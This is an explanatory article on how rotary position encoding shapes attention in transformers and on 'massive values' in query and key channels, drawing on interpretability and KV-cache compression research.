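# Massive Values in Attention Queries and Keys, and How Transformers Use Position

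## How attention scores are computed and how rotary encoding adds position

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by using an operation called attention, which lets each element draw information from the others. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Attention compares vectors, and this comparison doesn't account for word order, so designers have to add position information separately. Most current models do this with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates parts of the vectors by an angle that grows with position in the text. Models trained with RoPE tend to develop a few coordinates in these vectors that are several times larger than the rest. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calls them massive values. How they can affect a model's behaviour depends on how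 attention scores are calculated and how RoPE rotates the vectors.

### From tokens to attention weights

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token as the residual stream. It is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which both take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their output back to it. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

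Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three vectors from the residual stream at every token. The query encodes what to look for in the keys, the key encodes what the token can be matched on, and the value holds the information the token passes on when there is a match. According to Elhage and colleagues, these vectors typically have 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Each coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector is called a channel.

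To score a query against a key, the head multiplies them channel by channel, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of channels, d. The result is the attention logit. For the query of the token at position m and the key of the token at position n:

a(m, n) = (q_m · k_n) / √d

Dividing the dot product by √d, where d is the number of channels, keeps the scores in a workable range. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, explains that if the channels were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product would have variance d. With 128 channels, its typical size would be about 11, and dividing by √128 reduces that to about 1.

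The softmax then turns the logits of one query into attention weights. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

w(m, n) = exp(a(m, n)) / Σ_j exp(a(m, j))

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, and a final matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. Since a language model has to predict the next token, no token may attend to later ones. The causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the logit of every later token, which makes its weight exactly zero.

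Suppose a query can attend to three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent.

### Why only differences between logits count

Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would have given those same three weights. Adding a constant c to every logit of a query multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and the total by exp(c) as well, so the factor cancels:

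exp(a_n + c) / Σ_j exp(a_j + c) = exp(c) exp(a_n) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(a_j)) = exp(a_n) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

The constant may differ from one query to the next, as long as it is the same for all the keys that one query is compared with. The weights depend on the gaps between logits, and the ratio of two tokens' weights is the exponential of the gap between their logits. A lead of 1 therefore means 2.7 times the weight, and a lead of 5 means about 150 times.

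A channel can have large values and still not affect the attention weights. Each logit is a sum of contributions from all the channels. Suppose one channel has a value of 20 in the query and in the key of every token. In a head of 128 channels, it adds 400 to each dot product and about 35 to each logit, which may be more than all the other channels contribute together. Because it adds the same amount to every logit, the attention weights stay the same.

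### Rotating one pair of channels

These formulas use the positions m and n only as labels. If two earlier tokens swapped positions but kept their vectors, their weights would swap too, and the head's output would stay the same. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE to make the dot product depend on position, but only through the distance m − n.

The simplest case is a head with two channels. Its query is then an arrow in a plane, with length |q| and angle α, and its key is an arrow with length |k| and angle β. RoPE turns the query by mθ and the key by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. In coordinates, a pair (x₁, x₂) at position m becomes

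x₁′ = x₁ cos(mθ) − x₂ sin(mθ)
x₂′ = x₁ sin(mθ) + x₂ cos(mθ)

The dot product of two arrows in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Turning an arrow leaves its length alone. The angle between the turned arrows is (α + mθ) − (β + nθ), which rearranges to θ(m − n) + (α − β). With Δ for the distance m − n and φ for the starting angle α − β, the dot product after rotation is

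|q| |k| cos(θΔ + φ)

The attention score depends on the two positions only through their difference. If θ is 1 radian, rotation changes the angle between a query at position 7 and a key at position 5 by 2 radians. The change is the same if that query is at position 107 and that key is at position 105. EleutherAI, a research group that wrote an early English-language explanation of the method in 2021, explains that moving both tokens by the same amount turns both vectors equally, so the angle between them doesn't change. Su and colleagues derived the formula by requiring that the score depend only on content and relative position, then solving for a function that meets this requirement.

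RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values. Rotation preserves the length of a pair but can shift magnitude from one of its two channels to the other. For example, a quarter turn changes (10, 0) to (0, 10). A plot of single channels can therefore look different before and after rotation. *TriAttention* (2026), a method for shrinking the store of past keys and values that a model keeps while it generates text, uses the terms pre-RoPE and post-RoPE for these two stages.

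### The whole logit as a sum of cosines

A real head has more than two channels, and RoPE treats them as d/2 separate pairs, each with its own angle per token θ_i. The dot product of the full vectors is the sum of the dot products of the pairs, so

logit(Δ) = (1/√d) Σ_i |q_i| |k_i| cos(θ_i Δ + φ_i)

*TriAttention* writes the logit in this form, without the scale factor. Each pair contributes a wave over distance, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase each have a concrete meaning.

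The amplitude |q_i| |k_i| is the length of the query's pair times the length of the key's pair, and it is the most the pair can add to or subtract from the sum. The phase φ_i is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. It sets where the wave starts, which is at the top if the arrows point the same way and at the bottom if they point in opposite directions. The frequency θ_i, which the designer fixes before training, is how fast the wave oscillates as distance grows. The amplitudes and phases depend on the query and key, which are computed from the tokens using the learned matrices.

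A negative phase moves the peak to a greater distance. If the fastest pair turns 1 radian per token and starts at −1 radian, its contribution is largest at distance one, the previous token. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that in the heads of Phi-1, a small language model, where the fastest pair is largest, query and key tend to start about 1 radian apart, in the direction that favours the previous token. (Jonasson measures the angle from query to key, which reverses its sign. The printed formula still has a plus sign, but the Phi-1 example only works with a minus.) More generally, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, prove that for any query and any chosen distance r, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. This follows from the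 cosine form, because setting every phase to −θ_i r makes every cosine reach its maximum when Δ equals r.

With RoPE, a head may favour near tokens or far ones, depending on its phases, although many people believe that scores always decay as tokens get further apart. Su and colleagues presented this decay as an advantage of RoPE. It does occur when all the phases are zero, because every wave starts at its top and the waves then drift out of step. Barbero and colleagues reproduced it with queries and keys whose entries were all ones. When they drew the entries at random from a normal distribution, the decay vanished, and they prove that the expected score is then zero at every distance.

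Some models rotate only part of each vector. According to Jonasson, Phi-1 rotates 32 of the 64 channels in each head, and the other 32 add an ordinary dot product that does not depend on the distance between tokens.

### The frequencies in a head of 128 channels

Su and colleagues took their frequencies from the original transformer's position encoding. Numbering the pairs from 0, pair i turns by

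θ_i = b^(−2i/d) radians per token

where b is the base, 10,000 in the original design. In a head of 128 channels there are 64 pairs, and each turns about 13 percent more slowly than the one before it. The table gives the results for a context of 4,096 tokens, the context being the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has heads and a context of this size.

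| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens for a full turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 65 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 45 | 0.00154 | 4,080 | 1.004 |
| 46 | 0.00133 | 4,712 | 0.87 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.65 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,410 | 0.075 |

The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens. The slowest would need about 54,000 tokens to complete one, and it rotates 27 degrees over the whole context. The slowest 18 of the 64 pairs, numbered 46 to 63, do not complete a turn within the context.

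For the fastest pair in the table, moving one token can take the cosine from 1 to 0.54. For the slowest pair, the same move changes the cosine by at most about 1/8,700, so this pair is useless for telling neighbouring tokens apart. Over long distances, the slowest pair's effect depends on its phase. If it starts at its peak, its contribution is still 89 percent of its amplitude at the far end of the context. If it starts a quarter turn later, at zero, its contribution falls to minus 45 percent of its amplitude over the same distance, which substantially lowers the scores of distant tokens if the amplitude is large.

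Many newer models use a larger base, which slows every pair except the first. Llama 3 uses 500,000. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) calculates that with this base, 128 channels and a context of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest about one hundredth of a turn. By the formula above, 22 of the 64 pairs do not complete a turn, even though the context is eight times longer.

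### Where the two channels of a pair sit

The mathematics works the same way whichever two channels form a pair, and software follows two conventions. Su and colleagues pair neighbouring channels, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The other convention splits the vector in half and pairs channel i with channel i + d/2, so in a head of 128 channels, channel 50 goes with channel 114. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the halves as a "real" and an "imaginary" part that share one rotation at each index. EleutherAI published code for both conventions, and Jonasson notes that the half-split layout is the usual one in Transformers, a widely used software library for running these models.

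A model trained under either convention can be converted to the other by reordering the channels of its queries and keys in the same way, since that leaves every dot product unchanged. But the layout affects how a plot of channel sizes looks. The 18 slow pairs in the table occupy channels 92 to 127 under the neighbour layout, but channels 46 to 63 and 110 to 127 under the half-split layout. Jonasson's plot of Phi-1 therefore shows two bands of large values, which are the two halves of the same few pairs. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses the neighbour layout, so Jonasson had to reorder its channels before comparing it with the other models. Anyone who assumes the wrong layout will combine channels that never rotate together.

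### Other ways of supplying position

Before RoPE, models usually added a position vector to each token's vector at the bottom of the network. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves and got nearly identical results with learned vectors. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) uses learned absolute positions, which means that training produces one vector for each place in the context and none for places beyond it. The dot product of a query and a key then expands into four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The network has to derive relative distance from these terms, whereas RoPE builds it into every head. In EleutherAI's tests on small models trained on web text, the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.76 with RoPE and 2.81 with learned absolute positions.

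A model can also use no explicit position encoding (NoPE), in which case the logit is the plain dot product of the query and key. The model can still pick up order because the causal mask gives each token a different number of predecessors. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of one half at the second position and one hundredth at the hundredth, and later layers can use that weight as a position signal. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that transformers could in principle recover absolute position this way, but they question its practical relevance because it relies on a theorem about what networks can approximate. They also prove that without an encoding no head can produce the sharp, purely positional patterns that RoPE allows, such as always attending to the previous token.

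## What counts as a massive value and where they are found

Jin and colleagues define a massive value as a property of a whole channel over a whole prompt. The queries of one head form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each channel. For each column they take the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Q(s, h, d) is the query entry of token s in channel d of head h, the norm is

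M(h, d) = √( Σ_s Q(s, h, d)² )

They then compare each norm with the average over all D channels of the same head. The channel is massive if

M(h, d) > λ · (1/D) Σ_d′ M(h, d′)

with λ set to 5. The test for keys is identical.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens and a head has 128 channels. In 127 of the channels, the entries are 1, −2 and 2, so each channel's norm is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. In the last channel, the entries are 20, 20 and 10, so the norm is 30. The average norm is (127 × 3 + 30)/128 ≈ 3.2. The last channel is massive because its norm exceeds five times the average, which is about 16.

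In a head of only eight channels, the same large channel fails the test, because a single large value raises the average more when there are fewer channels. The average is (7 × 3 + 30)/8 = 6.4 and the threshold is 32, so a value of 30 is too small even though it is ten times the size of the others.

For the same reason, only a few channels can be massive at once. The norms of all 128 channels add up to 128 times the average. If k channels each exceed five times the average, 5k must be less than 128, so k can be at most 25. Even 25 is unrealistic, because the norms of the other 103 channels would have to total less than three times the average, and each massive channel would be more than 170 times the size of a typical one. Llama-2-7B has about 1.4 massive query channels per head.

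### Bands across heads and models

More surprisingly, the large norms occur in the same channels across heads. Jin and colleagues plotted the norms for Llama-2-7B with heads along one axis and channels along the other, and the large norms formed bands running across the heads. Each head computes its queries and keys with its own matrices, so the only obvious link between channel 60 of one head and channel 60 of the next is RoPE, which rotates channels with the same number at the same rate in every head. Jin and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the bands, but this claim needs separate testing.

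They report that the bands appear in queries and keys but not in values, starting in the first layer. There are two clusters in mirrored positions, one in each half of the head's channels, as expected under the half-split layout.

The main text of the paper places the bands at low frequencies, but its appendix describes bright lines in "high-frequency regions". Measurements of Llama-2-7B in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) support the main text. Most of the energy was in a restricted range of low frequencies, both on general instructions and on school mathematics problems.

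Jin and colleagues also surveyed other models:

| Models | RoPE | Bands in queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Mistral v0.3, Phi-3, Falcon3, GPT-NeoX | Yes | Yes |
| LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, which take images as well as text | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT | No | No |
| Jamba, which mixes attention layers with layers of another type, Mamba | No | No |

Qwen2-VL uses a version of RoPE with separate components for time, height and width. The bands appear in its language model and, in a slightly different form, in the part that processes images. Jamba is a weaker comparison because its plots show only two heads, which makes it hard to tell whether large channels line up across heads.

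The table records whether stripes were visible in plots and gives no counts. The plots for text models come from a single prompt, a 64-word problem about a car approaching a tower. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* found that the frequency pattern stays largely stable across inputs, which makes the reliance on one prompt less of a concern. The pattern also doesn't require a large model. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports high norms in only a few frequency channels of a RoPE model with 124 million parameters, although the pattern differs in some respects from that of the much larger Gemma 7B.

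The size of massive values varies widely between models. According to *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026), the largest key magnitude in some layers of Qwen2.5-7B is more than 250 times the median, while in Mistral the ratio peaks at about 10. The bias, a learned constant that Qwen models add to every token's key, may partly explain the difference. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found bias entries as large as 402 in Qwen-1.5B and traced the extreme key channels of two small Qwen-derived models to such biases.

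### Earlier findings from cache compression

Engineers found the large key channels before anyone asked what they do, while trying to shrink the key-value cache. This cache stores past keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, but it can take up a lot of memory. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OPT-175B serving 512 requests at once, each with 512 tokens of prompt and 32 of output. The cache then takes 1.2 terabytes, 3.8 times as much as the model's weights.

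The simplest way to shrink the cache is quantization, which rounds each number to one of a few levels. With B bits there are 2^B levels, evenly spaced between the smallest and largest number in a group. Two bits give four levels, with a spacing of (max − min)/3.

One large number in a group can make the smaller numbers indistinguishable after rounding. Suppose a group contains −1, 0, 1 and 30. The levels are then −1, 9.3, 19.7 and 30, so the first three numbers all round to −1. When a group consists of entries from one token's key, a large channel causes this loss in the other channels of its group at every token. Grouping one channel's entries across many tokens instead keeps the large numbers together, so the ordinary channels keep their fine spacing.

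Liu and colleagues plotted the caches of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B and found that a few fixed key channels had very large magnitudes, while the values had no obvious pattern. When they rounded the keys of Llama-2-13B to two bits, grouping by token produced nearly five times as much error in the attention scores as grouping by channel. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the full-precision model scored 66.4. Grouping both keys and values by token reduced the score to 52.9, while grouping keys by channel and values by token gave 63.5.

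They group values by token to keep each token's rounding error separate, which helps because a head's output usually draws on a few tokens with high attention weights. This reason is unrelated to large channels. Grouping values by channel made the error in the head's output about 14 times larger.

*KVQuant* (2024) reached a similar result with LLaMA-7B. At three bits, grouping keys by channel and values by token reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.82 points. Its plots show that values also have outlier channels and tokens, but these are less extreme than the large key channels and follow no fixed arrangement. Neither paper focused on queries, but *No Token Left Behind* (2024), another compression study, described systematic outlier channels in both queries and keys.

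Later work has mostly tried to spread out the large channels or predict them. *RotateKV* (2025) multiplies the keys by a matrix that mixes channels, so that no single channel is much larger than the rest. This mixing is also called a rotation, but it is unrelated to position. *InnerQ* (2026) describes a more recent method, TurboQuant, which uses a random rotation and needs no sample data.

The channels can also be found without running any text through the model. *XQuant* (2025) predicted the large key channels of Mistral-7B from its weights with 97 percent accuracy. This fits the observation that the channels are fixed, since a channel that became large only for particular prompts would be hard to predict from the weights.

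*VAR-Q* (2026) tested whether the largest channels stay the same across prompts in models that generate images and video. For keys, 53 to 62 percent of the channels in the top one percent for one prompt remained there for all ten prompts in a set. For values, the share was 7 to 14 percent.

### Hard cases for the definition

Jin and colleagues chose the factor of five empirically, and no theory supports that particular value. A more serious problem is that several large channels can raise the average so much that none of them passes the threshold. Suppose 20 channels in a head of 128 have a norm of 15 and the other 108 have a norm of 1. The average is 3.19 and the threshold is 15.9, so the head has no massive values. A rule based on the median would catch all 20, because the median is still 1. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* uses a cutoff of three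 times the median, though it applies this to small blocks of key entries. *VAR-Q* selects a fixed percentage of the largest channels, so it finds "outliers" even in a head where all channels are about the same size. Counts from these papers are therefore not comparable.

Rotation can also change whether a channel counts as massive. For example, a fast pair might have norms of 7 and 0 before rotation, in a head where every other channel has a norm of 1. The channel with a norm of 7 is massive because it exceeds the threshold of 5.2. Over many turns, rotation divides the pair's magnitude about equally between its two channels, so each ends up with a norm of about 7/√2 = 4.9 and neither is massive.

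RoPE affects slow pairs less, provided the prompt is short. Jin and colleagues saw no significant difference in queries and keys before and after RoPE, whereas *KVQuant* found that large key channels became less consistent after it. Prompt length may explain the disagreement. In Llama-2-7B, pair 46 is the fastest that does not complete a turn within the context. It rotates about 6 degrees over 80 tokens, roughly the length of the problem about the car, but would rotate more than 150 degrees over the sample of about 2,000 tokens used in *KVQuant*. Rotation also makes keys harder to compress accurately. *KVQuant* lowered perplexity by another 0.82 points by compressing keys before rotation, and *RotateKV* measured a 145 percent increase in quantization error after RoPE.

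The L2 norm also cannot distinguish a channel that is large at every token from a channel with one huge entry. Over 100 tokens, a channel with a constant value of 6 has a norm of 60, and so does a channel with a single entry of 60 and zeros elsewhere. If the other channels have entries of about 1, their norms are about 10, so these two channels both count as massive. Over 400 tokens, the ordinary norms rise to about 20 and the constant channel's norm rises to 120. The norm of the channel with one large entry stays at 60, which is only about three times the average, so it no longer counts as massive.

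In keys, large channels are usually much closer to constant across tokens. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) describes large key channels in which nearly all tokens have similarly high values and a few have unusually low ones. *OScaR* (2026) also finds a few tokens with very small queries, keys and values, which coincide with attention sinks, the tokens that draw heavy attention whatever their meaning. But large channels are not strictly constant. *MILLION* (2025) found that certain key channels also vary much more from token to token than others.

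The last difficulty is that massive values are defined by channel, while the logit depends on the length of a rotary pair. A pair can have the same length whether its magnitude sits in one channel or in both. In the example above, norms of 7 and 0 give one massive channel, and norms of 4.9 and 4.9 give none. Jonasson avoids this by working with pairs before rotation. He averages the query or key vectors of a pair over all positions and takes the length of the average. Vectors that point in different directions cancel, so a pair that is large but inconsistent gets a low score. *TriAttention* instead multiplies the average length of the query's pair by that of the key's pair. This is closest to what enters the logit, since a large query channel contributes little if the matching key channel is close to zero.

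Measuring pairs before rotation and looking at queries and keys together makes sense for most purposes. The channel-based definition is still a useful quick test for slow pairs, where most of the reported bands lie, but a count of zero massive values doesn't show that a head's channels have similar magnitudes.

### Models that normalise queries and keys

Many newer models, including the Qwen3 family, use QK-norm. It rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product, then multiplies each channel by a learned factor called the gain. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) explains that QK-norm stops logits from growing too large but also removes much of the information that the length of a token's query or key could carry.

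A fixed total length still allows an uneven distribution over channels. In a head of 128 channels, the usual form of QK-norm makes the squares of the entries add up to 128 before the gain. If one entry were 7 at every token, it would use 49 of the 128 and leave the other 127 entries at about 0.79 each, so its channel would easily qualify as massive. The gain can widen the gap further. In Qwen3 all query heads of a layer share one gain vector, and so do all key heads, so a single large gain could create a band across heads. QK-norm does make it hard for a spike at a single token to make a channel massive. Before the gain, no entry can exceed √128, or about 11.3, and in a prompt of 100 tokens one entry of that size is not enough if the channel is otherwise ordinary.

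The most direct evidence comes from *VAR-Q*, which studied image and video generators rather than language models. It identified 35 to 42 percent of the largest key channels from the sizes of the key weights alone. In models that normalise their keys, including the gain in the calculation raised that share, so the learned gain had evidently not evened out the channels.

For text models the evidence is less direct. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) found several bands of important rotary frequencies in Qwen3-4B, whose positions vary with depth, but it measured how much attention depends on each frequency, not channel norms. *TriAttention* found strong Q/K concentration in Qwen3-8B, meaning that the queries or keys of a head cluster around one fixed, non-zero vector before rotation. It measured this by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length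 of the vectors. This ratio equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and it was above 0.95 in 84.7 percent of heads. This is compatible with massive values but does not establish them, because vectors can point the same way and still have entries of equal size.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that QK-norm reduced an outlier ratio from 28.3 to 6.8 in a model with 290 million parameters. That ratio describes the residual stream, so it is weak evidence about queries and keys. Nobody appears to have published a count of the query and key values that exceed five times the average in a text model with QK-norm.

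### Models with latent attention

In multi-head latent attention (MLA), each head's key has a content part and a positional part, and RoPE rotates only the positional part. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, the model compresses the information for keys and values into one short latent vector per token and stores that vector. RoPE would interfere with this compression, so the model applies RoPE to a separate small key, which serves as the positional part.

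Large channels occur in the positional part of at least one such model. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 64 of each head's 192 channels rotate. Jonasson looked only at those 64 and found large rotary pairs of the same kind as in Phi-1 and Llama-2-7B. Because all heads in a layer share a single rotary key, the key bands must line up across heads, so only the alignment of the queries is informative.

*TriAttention* found that 96.6 percent of heads in GLM-4.7-Flash, another model with MLA, had a concentration ratio above 0.95, a larger share than in Qwen3-8B. The ratio measures how concentrated the directions are, not the size of individual channels.

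Work on compression suggests that the latent vector may also have uneven channels. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) applies its treatment for key outliers to the latent vector and leaves the smaller positional part at 16 bits. *RoLaQ* (2026) uses a learned rotation to compress the latent vector to two bits. But the model computes the latent vector before it computes separate keys for each head, so a large channel there is not a massive value as Jin and colleagues define it. No published work seems to apply their count to the complete queries and keys of an MLA model, including the content part.

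## When a large channel dominates attention and when it cancels out

Attention weights depend only on differences between logits, so a large channel can make up most of a logit and still have no effect on where a head attends. "Dominant" can therefore mean three things when a paper applies it to a channel or rotary pair. The pair may contribute most of the logit's size, or most of the logit's variation from one key to the next. It may also have the largest causal effect on the head's output, so that removing it would change the output more than removing any other pair. A pair can be dominant in one sense and unimportant in the others.

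### An example with three keys

Suppose a query can attend to three tokens and the head has two rotary pairs, one large and one small. The table shows what each pair adds to the three logits after division by √d, and the resulting attention weights.

| Large pair adds | Small pair adds | Logits | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 2, 0, −1 | 42, 40, 39 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| 40, 39, 37 | 2, 0, −1 | 42, 39, 36 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 |
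| 37, 39, 40 | 2, 0, −1 | 39, 39, 39 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

In the first row, the large pair contributes 40 of the first logit's 42, but the small pair alone determines the weights. Without the large pair, the logits would be 2, 0 and −1, and the weights would be the same. If the small pair were removed instead, each token would get a weight of one third.

In the second row, the large pair's contribution varies by 3 across the tokens, as much as the small pair's. One way to divide the variance of a sum among its parts is by each part's covariance with the total. By that measure, each pair accounts for half of the variance of the logits, even though the large pair is about 20 times the size of the small one. In the third row, the large pair's contributions are in reverse order and completely cancel the small pair's preference.

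Variation across keys doesn't always change the head's output. If all three tokens had the same value vector, the head would output that vector whatever the weights were. The effect on the weights also depends on which token's logit changes. In the second row, adding 2 to the second token's logit would lower the first token's weight from 0.95 to 0.73, but adding 2 to the third token's logit would lower it only to 0.94.

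### What the length of a pair can show

Size is the easiest of the three to measure. A pair's contribution to the dot product can't exceed its amplitude in either direction:

|q_i · k_i| ≤ |q_i| |k_i|

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and its right-hand side is the pair's norm product. Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of query and key pairs in Gemma 7B because of this bound. They averaged the lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer. The slowest pairs were much longer on average than the others, and Barbero and colleagues inferred that these pairs probably influence the dot product most.

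A small bound shows that a pair has little effect on its own, although many such pairs together might matter. Let B be the largest scaled norm product that a pair reaches for one query. The pair's contributions to that query's logits then lie between −B and B, so removing the pair changes the gap between two logits by at most 2B and the ratio of their weights by at most a factor of exp(2B). If B is 0.05, the ratio changes by no more than about 10 percent. A large bound shows only that a large effect is possible. In the first row of the table, the bound allows the ratio of two weights to change by a factor of up to exp(80) when the large pair is removed, but removing it changes nothing.

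*TriAttention* ranks a head's pairs by the product of their average query and key lengths, C_i = E[|q_i|] · E[|k_i|], where E is the average over tokens in a sample of text. The paper plots the top two pairs of each head and reports that they account for most of the logit's magnitude, which is dominance in the first sense, but it doesn't give a percentage. The ranking ignores the cosine, so a pair that adds 40 to every logit and a pair that subtracts 40 from every logit would rank equally.

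Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EliteKV*, tested whether ranking by length picks the right pairs for a practical purpose. To compress the cache of past keys and values, they wanted to stop rotating most pairs and keep the rotation only where a head needs it. Their search starts with no pair rotated. It tries rotating each pair in turn, keeps the one that brings the attention scores closest to those of the original model, and repeats this until it has chosen the desired number. They compared the search with choosing the longest pairs and with spreading the choice evenly over the frequencies. With all 64 pairs of each head rotated, Llama-2-7B averaged 58.14 on eight benchmarks. After a short period of retraining, the modified versions scored as follows:

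| Pairs still rotated | Even spread | Longest pairs | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58.33 | 58.24 | 58.54 |
| 16 | 58.11 | 58.30 | 58.62 |
| 8 | 57.69 | 58.00 | 58.45 |
| 4 | 57.49 | 57.84 | 58.16 |

The search scored higher than the ranking by length at every setting, but by less than half a point, so length is a usable guide to which pairs need their rotation. However, the pairs the search chose were often not the largest. In most heads they were mostly medium-frequency pairs, whereas the massive values of Llama-2-7B lie in slow pairs. This difference is partly a result of the method, because over short distances a slow pair contributes nearly the same amount with or without rotation. The search is therefore unlikely to choose it, however much it adds to the logit. *TriAttention* cites Zhou and colleagues when it introduces dominant frequencies, but it ranks pairs by size, whereas they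 rank pairs by how much the scores depend on rotating them.

### A large shared part of the keys

The first row of the example has a close counterpart in real models. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SageAttention*, a method for computing attention with 8-bit numbers, found that keys with large channels consist of a large offset that all tokens share and a small signal that differs from token to token. The shared offset makes rounding inaccurate, so they subtract the average key k̄ from every key before rounding. For a query q and the key of token n,

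q · (k_n − k̄) = q · k_n − q · k̄

The last term is the same for every token n, so it cancels in the softmax. In exact arithmetic, the subtraction therefore doesn't change the attention weights.

Rounding queries and keys to 8 bits token by token cut a quality score for the text-to-video model CogVideoX from 3.768 to 1.924. When the average key was subtracted before rounding, the score was 3.734. In the same comparison, the Llama model's perplexity after rounding was 5.824 with or without the subtraction, compared with 5.823 at full precision. The clearest evidence that a large shared offset causes harm therefore comes from image and video generators. *SageBwd* (2026), which extends 8-bit attention to training, found that subtracting the average key was necessary to keep pretraining stable.

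Subtracting the average query q̄, by contrast, removes the term q̄ · k_n from each score. This term varies from key to key, so it doesn't cancel and the software has to add it back. *SageBwd* found no consistent benefit from subtracting the average query. Because q̄ · k_n doesn't cancel, a massive query channel can affect attention even when its value is the same for every query. It multiplies the differences between keys in that channel, and so favours the same tokens for every query.

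In a model with RoPE, the cancellation applies to keys after rotation, because those are the keys that enter the dot product. Keys that are identical before rotation differ afterwards if they are at different positions. For example, if the slowest pair of Llama-2-7B has an amplitude of 40 and a phase of zero, its contribution falls by about 0.003 over 100 tokens, so it cancels almost perfectly. Over 4,096 tokens it falls by 4.4, which reduces the weight of the farthest token relative to the nearest by a factor of about 80.

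### Measuring effects on attention and output

A measure of a pair's importance should ignore any amount the pair adds equally to every logit. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* does this by removing one pair's contribution from all logits of a query, applying the softmax again and comparing the old and new weights. The score ranges from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights with no overlap. In the first row of the example, the large pair would score 0 and the small pair about 0.22. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), which studies heads that attend at fixed distances, also evaluates a frequency by how much its contribution varies across tokens.

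Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FASA*, measured how well a single pair predicts which tokens a head attends to most. They ranked the tokens by one pair's contribution alone and counted how many of the top 256 were also in the full head's top 256. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so constants don't affect this measure either. Across ten models, fewer than 1 percent of pairs matched more than 40 percent of the head's top tokens, and about nine in ten matched less than 15 percent.

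Combining pairs helped only gradually. The best 8 of a head's 64 pairs together recovered 49 percent of the top 256 tokens, and the best 16 recovered 60 percent, compared with 4 percent for a random choice of tokens. *TriAttention* reports that the two largest pairs supply most of the logit's magnitude, so these results from Wang and colleagues suggest that magnitude is concentrated in fewer pairs than the information that orders the tokens. The comparison is indirect, since they selected pairs by agreement and didn't test the largest ones separately.

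Mistral-7B averaged 47.8 on a long-text benchmark when it attended only to the 256 tokens that 16 pairs had ranked highest, against 47.4 with all tokens available. The model can evidently do without many of the tokens that this ranking missed.

To measure the effect on the output directly, Borbely, Salzmann and Verscheure (2026), in *HiSA*, derive how much a head's output o changes when one pair's contribution s_n disappears from the logit of each token n:

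change in o = Σ_n u_n (v_n − o) / (1 + Σ_n u_n), with u_n = w_n (exp(−s_n) − 1)

Here w_n is the original attention weight of token n and v_n is its value vector. A token whose value vector equals the output o adds nothing to the numerator. If s_n is the same for every token, u_n is a fixed multiple of w_n, so the numerator is that multiple of Σ w_n v_n − o. This difference is zero because o is defined as the weighted sum of the values.

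A pair can also matter by keeping a head from attending to a token, and the formula covers this case. If a pair subtracts 5 from the logit of a token with a weight of 0.001, removing the pair gives u_n = 0.001 × (exp(5) − 1), or about 0.15. The token then receives a noticeable share of the attention.

Borbely and colleagues applied this measure separately to different ranges of distance. For comparison, they replaced the key's pair with one from the same position in an unrelated document. In SmolLM-135M, a small language model, they tested the eight fastest-rotating pairs at distances where they had rotated by more than half a turn. The real contributions changed the output less than the unrelated ones did in 87 to 95 percent of the combinations of layer and distance, so training had evidently reduced the effect of the real ones.

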